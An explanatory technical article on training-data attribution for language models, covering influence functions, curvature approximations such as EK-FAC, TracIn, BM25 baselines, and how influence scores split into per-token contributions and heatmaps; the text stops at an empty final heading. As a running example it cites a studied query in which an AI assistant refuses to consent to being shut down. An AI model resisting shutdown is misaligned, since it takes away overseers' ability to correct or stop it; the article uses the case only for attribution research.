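# Splitting training-data influence on generated text into token contributions

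## How a training document gets an influence score

Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples led a machine learning model to behave as it does. For a language model, an attribution method usually starts from a text the model produced and gives each training document an influence score, which estimates how much the document raised or lowered the probability of that text. Researchers use these scores to debug models, choose training data, and judge whether a model repeated something it had memorised or generalised from loosely related material. Many methods derive from the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis. Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017.

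### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. At each point in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in the training documents.

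The probability of a longer passage is the product of these next-token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a prompt $p$ and a completion made of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

$$\log P(c \mid p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid p, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model completes the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", and each name is one token. If the model gives "George" a probability of 0.5 and then "Washington" 0.9, the completion has probability 0.45. The logarithms of the two token probabilities are about −0.69 and −0.11, which add up to about −0.80. The prompt's tokens affect both logarithms but add no terms to the sum.

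The loss on a training document, which training reduces, is the same kind of sum with the sign reversed, taken over all the document's tokens. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the plain sum. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) divides it by the number of tokens, so each token of a long document counts for less.

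### The question and the formula

The prompt and completion together form the query. In one query that Grosse and colleagues studied, a user tells an AI assistant that the experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The completion is the assistant's refusal, which begins "That is unfortunate news."

To attribute this reply to training data, a researcher first picks a measurement function, which is a number computed from the model. The influence score will describe how that number changes. The usual choice is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, but any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters would work. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also measures influence on the contrast between two sentences. It subtracts a document's influence on an incorrect sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence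 on the correct version, "The boy hurt himself".

An influence function estimates how the completion's log-probability would change if this document were added to the training data. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once for each document of interest, which is infeasible at the scale of a language model. The influence function instead uses the effect of a very small change. The document gets a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective, and we calculate how fast the best-fitting parameters move as $\epsilon$ grows from zero.

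Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the derivation in full, and its core is short. At the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the training loss, the gradient of that loss is zero. The extra weight adds a new term, $\epsilon \nabla L(d, \theta)$, where $L(d, \theta)$ is the loss on document $d$. The parameters must therefore shift until the total gradient is zero again. A small shift $\Delta\theta$ changes the original gradient by $H \Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. Setting the two changes to cancel gives $\Delta\theta = -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(d, \theta)$. The measurement function $f$ changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this shift, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence function:

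$$I(d) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(d, \theta).$$

The factor on the left is the query gradient. For each parameter, it measures how quickly the completion's log-probability would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The factor on the right is the training gradient, which measures how the document's loss changes with each parameter. With the minus sign in front, it points in the direction that training on the document would push the parameters. So a document scores highly when training on it would make the completion more likely.

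The middle factor, the inverse curvature, converts a document's push on the parameters into a change in their values. A push moves the parameters only a little in directions where the training loss rises steeply, because moving them would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data, but the same push moves them much further in a flat direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, the query gradient is (1, 1), and a document's push is (2, 0.1). Ignoring curvature, the score is 2.1, nearly all of it from the first parameter. If the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, the score becomes 2/10 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.2, most of it from the second.

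In practice, researchers multiply the query gradient by the inverse curvature only once, then take the inner product of the result with each candidate document's gradient. Computing the training gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would still take about as much compute as pretraining itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments and shared the gradient computation among dozens of queries.

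### Two choices of curvature

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion rows and a billion columns. It may also have no usable inverse, because training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature at that point can be zero or negative in some directions. The standard remedy is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number called the damping. The damping adds a little curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists. The new matrix is still far too large to store, and methods differ mainly in how they simplify it.

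The simplest choice is to replace it with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient, up to sign. This takes little compute, and it treats every direction in parameter space as equally easy to move in.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps much more of the structure. It treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then measures the curvature along each direction those matrices define. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing about three million numbers instead of a trillion. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced the technique to speed up training, and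 Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The benefit of these corrections depends on the test. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores tracked a directly optimised reference better than gradient dot products did. The sequences that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the query. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with models the size of GPT-2, saw no clear gain from the eigenvalue correction and left it out. Their method still corrects for curvature, so this result applies only to the eigenvalue correction.

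### A local approximation to retraining

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that this minimum is unique, and real networks violate both assumptions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of removing one example at a time and retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for multilayer neural networks.

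Bae and colleagues traced most of the gap to three causes. A network retrained from scratch can reach a different solution from one that continues from its current parameters. Damping holds the parameters near their current values. If the original training stopped early, the extra training changes the model whichever example is missing. Errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

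The estimates did match a more limited quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the final parameters and adjusts them to fit the document slightly better, with one penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving the parameters. An influence score approximates the result of that adjustment, so it is a local substitute for retraining, valid near the final parameters.

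An influence calculation around the final parameters would probably miss a document that mattered because it helped trigger a reorganisation of the network halfway through training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also hold the attention layers fixed and compute influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. Retraining the model is an imperfect check on the scores too, because its outcome varies with the randomness of each run.

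Some evidence still supports the scores. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that removing the documents these methods select changes a model's factual predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction or fact, and confirmed that the models learned it from those sentences. They then checked which documents had high influence scores. On average, these documents were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

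### TracIn and BM25

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn, a method closely related to influence functions that needs no curvature matrix. TracIn scores a training example by the total fall in the query's loss over the training steps that used that example. Replaying every step is impractical, so the practical version computes the gradient dot product at a few saved checkpoints of the model, multiplies each by the training step size, and adds up the results. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that with only the last checkpoint, this reduces to the plain gradient dot product.

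TracIn also handles copies differently from scores that predict the effect of deleting a document. If a corpus contains ten near-identical documents, deleting one may change nothing, and its deletion score should then be close to zero. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a weakness of the deletion approach, since the ten documents together may matter a great deal. TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

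BM25 is a ranking function from search engines that uses no language model. It adds up a weight for each query word found in a document. Rare words weigh more, repeated occurrences add progressively less, and long documents score lower for the same matches. BM25 serves as the word-overlap baseline. Attribution methods require much more computation, so one that cannot beat BM25 at finding relevant documents needs some other justification.

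On some tests, methods that need more computation do worse than simple word matching. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) attributes the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model to its pretraining data, and found that BM25 was better than the best gradient-based method at finding documents that state a given fact. The comparison is not entirely fair to the gradient methods, because a document can influence a prediction without stating the fact. When *DATE-LM* altered its data so that shared words no longer revealed the answer, the attribution methods did better than word matching. Displays of token scores help to show a separate matter, how much shared words raise the influence scores themselves.

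### Reading the number

The formula gives a rate of change per unit of weight. In a training set of $N$ documents, adding one more copy of a document corresponds to a weight of $1/N$, and Grosse and colleagues interpret their scores on this one-copy scale. A score of 1 means the extra copy would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by $e$, about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means the copy would raise the probability by about 10%, and a negative score means it would lower it.

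Grosse and colleagues found that scores are small in practice. Across eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, few sequences scored above 0.1 and none above 1. For a query in which an AI assistant turns down a bargain between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules, they display one sequence for each of two models. The sequence for the 810-million-parameter model scores 0.681, enough to nearly double the completion's probability. The sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model scores 0.126, enough to raise the probability by about 13%.

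A completion of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-probability of about −69. A document that shifts this by 0.1 contributes very little. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many training sequences together influenced the completions they studied.

This scale applies only to unnormalised scores. Some researchers divide the score by the size of the training gradient, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does, to stop documents with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues scale both gradients to unit length, so the score measures how closely their directions agree. Normalised scores can still rank documents, but they no longer translate into a change in probability.

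Even on the original scale, a single score per document doesn't show which tokens it comes from. Grosse and colleagues cut their training data into sequences of 512 tokens, so with a completion of 100 tokens, one score sums up 51,200 pairings of a training token with a completion token. A score of 0.1 might come almost entirely from one phrase in the document, or from a faint similarity of subject throughout. It might also be what remains after large positive and negative contributions have cancelled. The score also doesn't show which part of the completion the document affected. In the shutdown dialogue, a reader presumably wants to know where the refusal came from, but a document's score can come from making "That is unfortunate news" more likely. The document's loss and the completion's log-probability are both sums over tokens, so their gradients are sums too, and the score can be divided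 into parts that belong to single tokens.

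## Two ways to divide a score among tokens

An influence score is linear in each of its two gradients, so splitting both gradients by token turns the score into a sum over pairs of one completion token and one training token. Write $d_1, \dots, d_T$ for the document's tokens, and leave out the preceding text on which each probability depends. Then

$$I(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log P(c_i)^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \, \nabla \log P(d_t).$$

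The minus sign in the earlier formula has gone, because the document's loss is itself minus a sum of log-probabilities.

The pairs form a table with a row for each completion token and a column for each training token. Each cell is an estimate of how fast the completion token's log-probability would rise as training put more weight on predicting that training token. Summing a row gives the whole document's influence on one completion token, and summing a column gives one training token's influence on the whole completion. These sums are exact for any curvature matrix, so the split adds no error beyond what the document's score already has.

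Researchers often compute only part of the table. Yu and colleagues ask questions with one-token answers, so their table has a single row. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that a "per-token influence" computed with EK-FAC normally means the effect of one training token on the entire query, without dividing that effect among the completion's tokens.

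### Loss terms and positions

The double sum splits the document's gradient by loss term, so each training token gets the influence that comes from the gradient of its own loss. The coloured displays that Grosse and colleagues published mostly use a different split, by position in the text. Both splits add up to the same score, but they can assign the most influence to different tokens.

The two ways of dividing a score differ because of how a transformer processes text. At each position, every layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list. The multilayer perceptron layers process each position separately, using the same weights at every position. The attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A prediction late in a document therefore depends on what the layers computed at many earlier positions.

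Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, follows these dependencies in reverse. Starting from the loss on one token, it computes how that loss would change if a layer's output changed at the position of the prediction, and then at each earlier position that fed into it. One token's loss thus contributes to the weight gradient at several positions. Each piece of the gradient comes from one token's loss and arises at one position. Adding up the pieces for each loss gives the split by loss term, and adding them up for each position gives the split by position.

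Take an invented document of three tokens. The model reads a start marker at position 1 and predicts the first token there. At position 2 it reads the first token and predicts the second, and at position 3 it reads the second and predicts the third. Suppose the pieces of the document's influence score are these:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Share by loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
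| Loss on token 1 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Loss on token 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | 0.20 |
| Loss on token 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share by position | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The dashes mark cells that must be empty because a prediction cannot depend on later positions. By loss term, the third token has the largest share, 0.30, and the first has the smallest. By position, the largest share is 0.35, at position 1, where the model predicted the first token. More than half of that 0.35 comes from the loss on the third token, which depends on position 1 through attention.

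A display by position also needs a rule for which token to colour. Grosse and colleagues colour the input token at each position, which comes just before the token the model predicts there. If a document is influential because it teaches the model to predict "George" in "President George Washington", they colour "President". In the invented document, this convention would put the 0.35 on the start marker. The third token would get no colour, although it has the largest share by loss term.

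The two splits give the same result in a transformer's last multilayer perceptron layer. No attention layer follows it, so its output at a position affects only the prediction at that position, and all off-diagonal cells are zero. The splits can differ only in earlier layers.

The score can also be divided among the query's tokens in both ways. Dividing by loss term gives shares only to the completion's tokens, since the prompt adds no terms to the log-probability. Dividing by position gives shares to the prompt's tokens as well, because the completion's loss backpropagates through attention to the prompt's positions. A display that colours words in the prompt must therefore divide the score by position or by some other method that doesn't use loss terms.

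### The product formula for a pair of positions

The split by position has a simple form in a linear layer, which multiplies its input activations by a weight matrix. Let $a_s$ be the layer's input at position $s$, and let $g_s$ be the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the layer's output there. The gradient of the weights is

$$\nabla_W L(d) = \sum_{s} g_s \, a_s^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entries multiply one number from $g_s$ by one number from $a_s$. The query has the same structure, with its own activations $a'_u$ and output gradients $g'_u$ at each position $u$. If we ignore curvature, the contribution of one position in the document paired with one in the query is

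$$\langle g_s a_s^{\top}, \; g'_u a_u'^{\top} \rangle = (g_s \cdot g'_u)\,(a_s \cdot a'_u).$$

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for training-data attribution built around this identity. For example, let $a = (1, 2)$ and $g = (3, 1)$ at one position, and $a' = (2, 0)$ and $g' = (1, 1)$ at the other. The two outer products are matrices with rows (3, 6), (1, 2) and rows (2, 0), (2, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 6 + 2 = 8. Multiplying the dot products $g \cdot g' = 4$ and $a \cdot a' = 2$ also gives 8.

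The product of the activations is large when the layer receives similar inputs at the two positions. The product of the output gradients is large when a similar change in the layer's output would help both predictions. A pair contributes a lot only if neither product is near zero. Two positions with nearly identical inputs can make a large negative contribution if the output changes that would help their predictions point in opposite directions.

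Liu and colleagues extend the formula to the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of activations. This layer's input is a vector with a 1 for the token and 0 everywhere else. The product of the input activations at two positions is therefore 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't, so the layer contributes nothing unless the document and the query share a token. Grosse and colleagues hold the embedding layer fixed when they compute influence scores, which removes this source of word matching.

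At the other end of the network, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of product to estimate how training on one token affects another during GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It multiplies the product of the final activations at the two positions by the product of the prediction errors. Each error is a vector with a 1 at the correct token, minus the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the same word comes next in both places, the model gave it a probability of 0.2 each time, and the rest of the probability fell on different words in each place. The errors' product is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If different words come next and the two predictions have no words in common, it is zero. The full inner product has a further term that depends on the output weights, which the paper drops to save computation, on the hypothesis that the final activations capture enough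 of the similarity between tokens.

### What the curvature correction does to the product

K-FAC is EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction. Call a layer's two small matrices $A$, for its inputs, and $S$, for the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC can apply the inverse curvature to each side separately, so a pair of positions contributes

$$(g_s^{\top} S^{-1} g'_u)\,(a_s^{\top} A^{-1} a'_u).$$

This is still the product of one number for the output gradients and one for the activations. Curvature only changes how each similarity is measured, giving less weight to directions in which activations or gradients vary a lot across the training data. The score factors exactly only if damping is added to $A$ and $S$ separately rather than to the combined matrix.

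EK-FAC breaks the product even without damping, because it measures the curvature separately for every combination of an input direction and an output direction. Suppose there are two directions on each side. K-FAC might give the inputs curvatures of 1 and 3 and the outputs 1 and 2, which makes the four combinations 1, 2, 3 and 6. If EK-FAC measures the last one as 4, no pair of lists will multiply to give 1, 2, 3 and 4 in those places. The contribution of a pair of positions becomes

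$$\sum_{j,k} \frac{(\alpha_j \alpha'_j)(\beta_k \beta'_k)}{\Lambda_{jk} + \lambda},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the part of the activations along input direction $j$, $\beta_k$ is the part of the output gradient along output direction $k$, the primes mark the query, and $\Lambda_{jk}$ is the measured curvature. The pair still has a definite contribution, and the contributions of all pairs still add up to the layer's part of the score. But nobody can say any more that a cell is large because the activations were this similar and the output gradients that similar.

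The correction matters for text because tokens in a sequence are not independent. Grosse and colleagues first estimate $A$ and $S$ as if they were, then measure each $\Lambda_{jk}$ from gradients summed over the whole sequence. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the curvature would be 512 times that of a single position if the gradients at different positions were unrelated, and $512^2$ times if they were identical. They expect directions that encode grammatical roles to be closer to the unrelated case and directions that encode a document's topic to show long-range correlations. If that is right, EK-FAC reduces the contribution of shared topic more than K-FAC would. A token's share therefore depends partly on how gradients at different positions correlate across the training data, even though the formula assigns that share to a single position.

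### Layers as well as tokens

K-FAC and EK-FAC both treat layers as independent, so the score is also a sum over layers. Grosse and colleagues combine this with the split by position. If $q_\ell$ is the part of the query gradient in layer $\ell$, and $r_{\ell,s}$ is the part of the document's log-probability gradient that arises in that layer at position $s$, then

$$I(d) \approx \sum_{\ell} \sum_{s} q_\ell^{\top} (\hat{G}_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} r_{\ell,s},$$

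where $\hat{G}_\ell$ is the layer's approximate curvature.

They plot one sequence that is influential for the shutdown dialogue this way, with 512 tokens along one axis and the layers, grouped into nine blocks, along the other. Summing over layers gives the token display, and summing over tokens shows where in the network the influence lies. On average, they found influence spread about evenly across the layers. The sequences that scored highest in the lower and upper layers were closer to the query in wording, while those for the middle layers were related to it more abstractly. A token display that sums over all layers mixes these patterns.

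Yu and colleagues describe the layer-wise calculation as a requirement for token scores, and they built adjusted versions of methods that lack it, such as TRAK, which compresses each document's whole gradient with a random projection and compares the results. But a token split needs only linearity. It would still be possible with a curvature matrix that linked the layers, though there would be no obvious way to assign the influence that passes between two layers to either one. The layer-wise calculation makes the split practical to compute, because activations and output gradients are available one layer at a time.

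### What each split costs

Splitting a document's score by position takes almost no extra computation. For each layer $\ell$, the preconditioned query gradient, which is the query gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature, forms a matrix $R_\ell$. The share of position $s$ in that layer is $g_s^{\top} R_\ell \, a_s$, up to sign. The backward pass that computes the document's gradient already produces $g_s$ and $a_s$. Evaluating the expression at every position takes about as many multiplications as forming the document's weight gradient. Liu and colleagues provide this position score for gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC, since the three differ only in $R_\ell$.

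Splitting the document's score by loss term takes two forward passes. Grosse and colleagues move the parameters a small step along the preconditioned query gradient and compare each training token's log-probability before and after. This gives the shares of all the document's tokens without a separate backward pass for each one, which would seem necessary because backpropagation adds the loss terms' gradients together.

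The completion side is harder when the aim is to search a corpus, because each completion token needs its own gradient, multiplied by the inverse curvature and compared with every candidate document. A completion of 100 tokens therefore requires 100 queries instead of one. Kreer and colleagues conclude that classical influence functions need a separate scoring pass for every token, which makes them impractical for a full table of token pairs. They add that a simple implementation that kept the loss terms separate in one backward pass would need memory proportional to the sequence length.

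That conclusion is probably too strong for short completions. To share the training gradients among many queries, Grosse and colleagues store each preconditioned query gradient as a matrix of rank 32, which changes the scores very little. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. They can keep hundreds of queries in memory at this size, and those queries could mathematically be the individual tokens of one completion.

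The compute requirements also reverse once a search has produced a short list of documents. The formula is symmetric, so we can multiply the inverse curvature by a document's gradient instead of the query's. Two forward passes over the query then give that document's influence on every completion token. To learn which part of a 100-token answer each of ten documents affected, we need ten preconditioned gradients instead of 100.

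A full table of position pairs takes less computation than a full table of loss-term pairs, because the product formula computes it from quantities that two backward passes already supply. The computation grows with the square of the sequence length. For two sequences of 512 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the table takes about 2 billion multiplications, by Liu and colleagues' operation counts. Forming both weight gradients and comparing them takes about 17 billion and gives only the total. Forming the gradients is better for long sequences, or when each gradient is compared with many others. Their library estimates the computation for both approaches at each layer and uses whichever takes less. With these and other optimizations, it ran all three methods on a 110-billion-parameter model using four GPUs.

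### What "token-wise" means in RapidIn

*Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024) introduced RapidIn, a system that estimates which training examples led to a given piece of generated text. RapidIn retrieves whole training examples, despite the "token-wise" in the title. It compresses each example's gradient more than 200,000-fold and stores the result. For each query, it compresses the query's gradient in the same way and takes its inner product with each stored vector, which lets it search the collection within minutes.

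In the released code, huawei-lin's *RapidIn*, token-wise calculation is an optional setting that is off by default. The code compresses each training example's gradient by shuffling its entries, giving them random signs and adding them up in groups, which leaves 65,536 numbers at the default setting. The contributions of the example's tokens are summed before this compression, so the stored vector doesn't show what each token contributed. A user can still divide the score among the generated tokens by computing and compressing a gradient for each one and comparing it with the same stored vectors. These scores show which generated token a training example affected, but not which words in the example were responsible.

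Yazdanfar, in an article named after the paper, writes that RapidIn can also scale each layer's part of a gradient to unit length before compressing it. The token scores will then add up to the score of the whole text only if RapidIn scales every generated token's gradient by the full gradient's factors, not by its own.

### Scores that need more care

Any score that depends on the length of a gradient raises the same problem. One example is cosine similarity, the dot product of gradients scaled to unit length. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) examines LESS, which uses cosine similarity to choose fine-tuning examples so that an answer's length does not affect the ranking through the size of its gradient. A cosine can be split exactly if each token's dot product is divided by the gradient lengths for the whole document and the whole query. Separate cosines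 for each token do not add up to anything useful.

Even the exact split of a cosine can mislead. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 0), and a document has two tokens with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4). The document's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The first token's share is 0.6 and the second's is zero. Without the second token the cosine would be 1, so that token lowers the score by 0.4 even though its share is zero. This happens because it lengthens the document's gradient without changing the dot product with the query gradient. With a plain dot product, removing a token whose share is zero would not change the score.

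Kreer and colleagues normalise each pair of tokens separately for their displays, so every cell is a correlation between −1 and 1. This makes pairs easier to compare, since tokens whose losses vary a lot no longer dominate, but the cells don't sum to the document's influence.

Random projection makes token contributions harder to recover in practice. TRAK multiplies a document's flattened gradient by one large random matrix. Because this projection is linear, the projected gradients of single tokens still add up to the projected gradient of the document. But the projected vector no longer has the form of an outer product, and storing one vector per document keeps only the total. Recovering the token gradients requires recomputing them from the document.

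Liu and colleagues also support a projection that shrinks the activations and the output gradients separately. This preserves the product formula, so each position can still be scored, but storing the positions separately can take much more space. If the activations and gradients are each shrunk to 64 numbers per position, storing every position in a 512-token sequence takes 65,536 numbers per layer, while storing only their sum takes 4,096. By their storage rule, the sum is the better choice for any sequence longer than 32 tokens. A researcher who wants token scores later must either store the larger files or recompute the gradients of the documents that turn out to matter.

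Averaging the loss instead of summing it does not change the order of tokens within a document, but it does change comparisons between documents. Suppose the same phrase contributes 0.30 to the scores of a 50-token document and a 500-token document when the loss is summed. When the loss is averaged, the contributions are 0.006 and 0.0006. Yu and colleagues average, so their token scores need rescaling before they can be compared across documents of different lengths. Grosse and colleagues sum because the Gauss–Newton matrix then equals the Fisher information matrix, which they can estimate by sampling tokens from the model's own predictions. Since their sequences all have 512 tokens, averaging would have changed every token's contribution by the same factor.

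Some scores have no exact token split. Most language models train with a version of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. LESS compares the step Adam would take on an example, instead of the example's raw gradient, and that step is not linear in the gradient. On Adam's very first step, ignoring a tiny constant, each parameter moves up or down by a fixed amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If two tokens have gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter, they would separately produce steps of 1 and −1, which add up to 0. Together their gradient is 2, which produces a step of 1. Later in training, the running average of past gradients also adds a component that doesn't come from any token in the document.

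A researcher may therefore have to choose between a score that divides cleanly among tokens and one that follows the actual training more closely. Liu and colleagues tested AdamW-influence, which takes Adam's adjusted steps and tracks their effect through the rest of training. They retrained a GPT-2 model 50 times, leaving out a different training sequence each time, and measured the loss on 64 other sequences. The method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes in loss. Scores this accurate would be a good basis for deciding which documents mattered. A researcher could then compute a linear score such as EK-FAC on those documents to see which tokens were responsible, but the token contributions would add up to the EK-FAC score, not to the AdamW-influence score used to select the documents.

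## What a token's share does and does not measure

Researchers usually display token contributions as a heatmap, which prints the training document with a colour behind each token. Grosse and colleagues use red for positive contributions and teal for negative ones. Most of their heatmaps split the score by position, so a red word marks where a weight update arises and is not necessarily the word the model learned from.

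Heatmap colours are often relative, too. Liu and colleagues scale each heatmap separately because different methods produce scores of different sizes, and Yu and colleagues divide each token's score by the largest one in its document. After this scaling, the strongest token in a document with little influence looks the same as the strongest token in the most influential one.

### The word before the prediction

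Heatmaps by position colour the token before the predicted one, so the coloured token can be any word. For the query about the first President, Grosse and colleagues show a passage about Thanksgiving proclamations in which the token before "George" is often coloured. The name appears three times, after "President", after "since" and after a comma. A reader who forgot that the colour is shifted by one token might conclude that the model had learned something from the word "since".

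Moving every colour one token to the right only partly corrects for this. Liu and colleagues give an example from a 410-million-parameter model, with the prompt "The plain maskray is a species of stingray that feeds on caridean" and the completion "shrimp". In one training passage, the maskray's diet "consists predominantly of caridean shrimp", and K-FAC and EK-FAC assign most of the influence to "of caridean".

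The shift explains the colour at the end of "caridean", where the model predicts "shrimp". It doesn't explain the colour on "of", where the model predicts the start of "caridean", because the completion contains only "shrimp". Learning to predict "caridean" may also help with "shrimp", or the update at "of" may help the model predict "shrimp" later, when it draws on that position through attention. The heatmap doesn't show which explanation is right.

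The choice of curvature also affects which tokens contribute most. With a plain gradient dot product, the largest contributions in the same passage come from the last letters of "hunts", "mask" and two occurrences of "of".

### Context from both directions

A position's share depends on its activations, which carry information from all the earlier tokens, and its output gradient, which carries information from all the later losses. Grosse and colleagues warn that if attention gathers a sentence's content at its punctuation marks, a full stop could receive a large share even though removing some other token would matter more.

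Some models seem to store context this way. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the original model's activations at a single token. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. This shows that the information is present at those tokens, but not that the model uses it.

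Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether models rely on their activations at punctuation marks. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. Then, in one layer at a time, they either set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero or kept only those and set all the others to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the punctuation activations were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. This was true of one layer out of 24 in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma.

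The GPT-2 result is probably less striking than it sounds, because the prompts end with a question mark and a GPT-2 classifier normally bases its prediction on the last token, so that token has to matter in the late layers. A second experiment gives better evidence about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with the one from a different prompt, then asked about that other prompt's first sentence. The DeepSeek model gave the answer that fitted the other prompt about 60% of the time when they made the swap at layer 4, and about 20% at other layers. The swap barely changed Gemma's answers.

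None of these experiments computed influence scores, and the differences between models are large. A coloured full stop is therefore best read as a sign that something in the surrounding text was influential. Grosse and colleagues use the position split similarly, to find roughly which sentences or paragraphs were influential.

Splitting by loss term keeps later losses out of a token's share, but the loss on a token still depends on everything before it. In "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the share of "hydrogen" measures the effect of training the model to predict "hydrogen" after "Water is composed of". The same token after "The bomb was made of" could have a very different share.

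### Positive and negative shares

Grosse and colleagues caution that the sign of a single token's share is hard to interpret, and report that they learned little from these signs. A negative share at a position means that the weight change from that position would, by itself, make the completion less likely. But training never applies that change by itself, because every position in the document updates the same weights at once.

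Suppose three neighbouring tokens have shares of 0.30, −0.12 and 0.02. The phrase contributes 0.20, so it is fair to say that it helped. But the document would not necessarily have helped more without the middle token. Removing that token would change the activations at later positions and the gradients at earlier ones, so the other two shares would change as well.

Estimation error also makes a token's share harder to interpret. Kreer and colleagues found that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, which they attributed to the randomly sampled model outputs that EK-FAC uses to estimate curvature. A share close to zero could presumably change sign between runs.

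The sign of even a large score can depend on the method. Kreer and colleagues used a photograph of a lemon as the query for an image classifier. EK-FAC and their own method, which samples many models close to the trained one, gave opposite signs to training images of oranges. They suggest that both signs may be right, because oranges could help the model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. Similarly, a passage about John Adams might make a language model more likely to produce a president's name next, but less likely to choose "George" from among those names.

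### Asking what would happen without the token

Yu and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues both say that a position's share does not measure what would have happened if the word there had been missing. Readers of a heatmap usually want to know this, and the direct way to find out is to edit the document and compute its influence score again.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derived the effect of such an edit. They imagine moving a little training weight from the original document $d$ to the edited document $d'$. The effect on the measurement function is the difference between the two influence scores:

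$$I(d') - I(d) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \big(\nabla L(d', \theta) - \nabla L(d, \theta)\big).$$

Only the weight has to change gradually, so the edit can be any size. Koh and Liang point out that this makes the formula suitable for text, where a word can't be changed gradually into another.

Testing every token in a 512-token sequence this way takes 512 new gradients. The differences also don't add up to the document's score. Suppose a document scores 0.6 and is useful only because "first" and "President" appear together. Deleting either word might lower the score to 0.1. This measure then assigns 0.5 to each word, for a total of 1.0, which is more than the document's score.

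Deletion also changes several things at once, because a token in a language model's training data serves as both a prediction target and context for later tokens. In "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the model first has to predict "hydrogen", and then uses it as context to predict "and oxygen". Deleting "hydrogen" removes both roles and creates a new task, predicting "and" straight after "of". Grosse and colleagues therefore define two measures, one for each role.

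### Output-token influence

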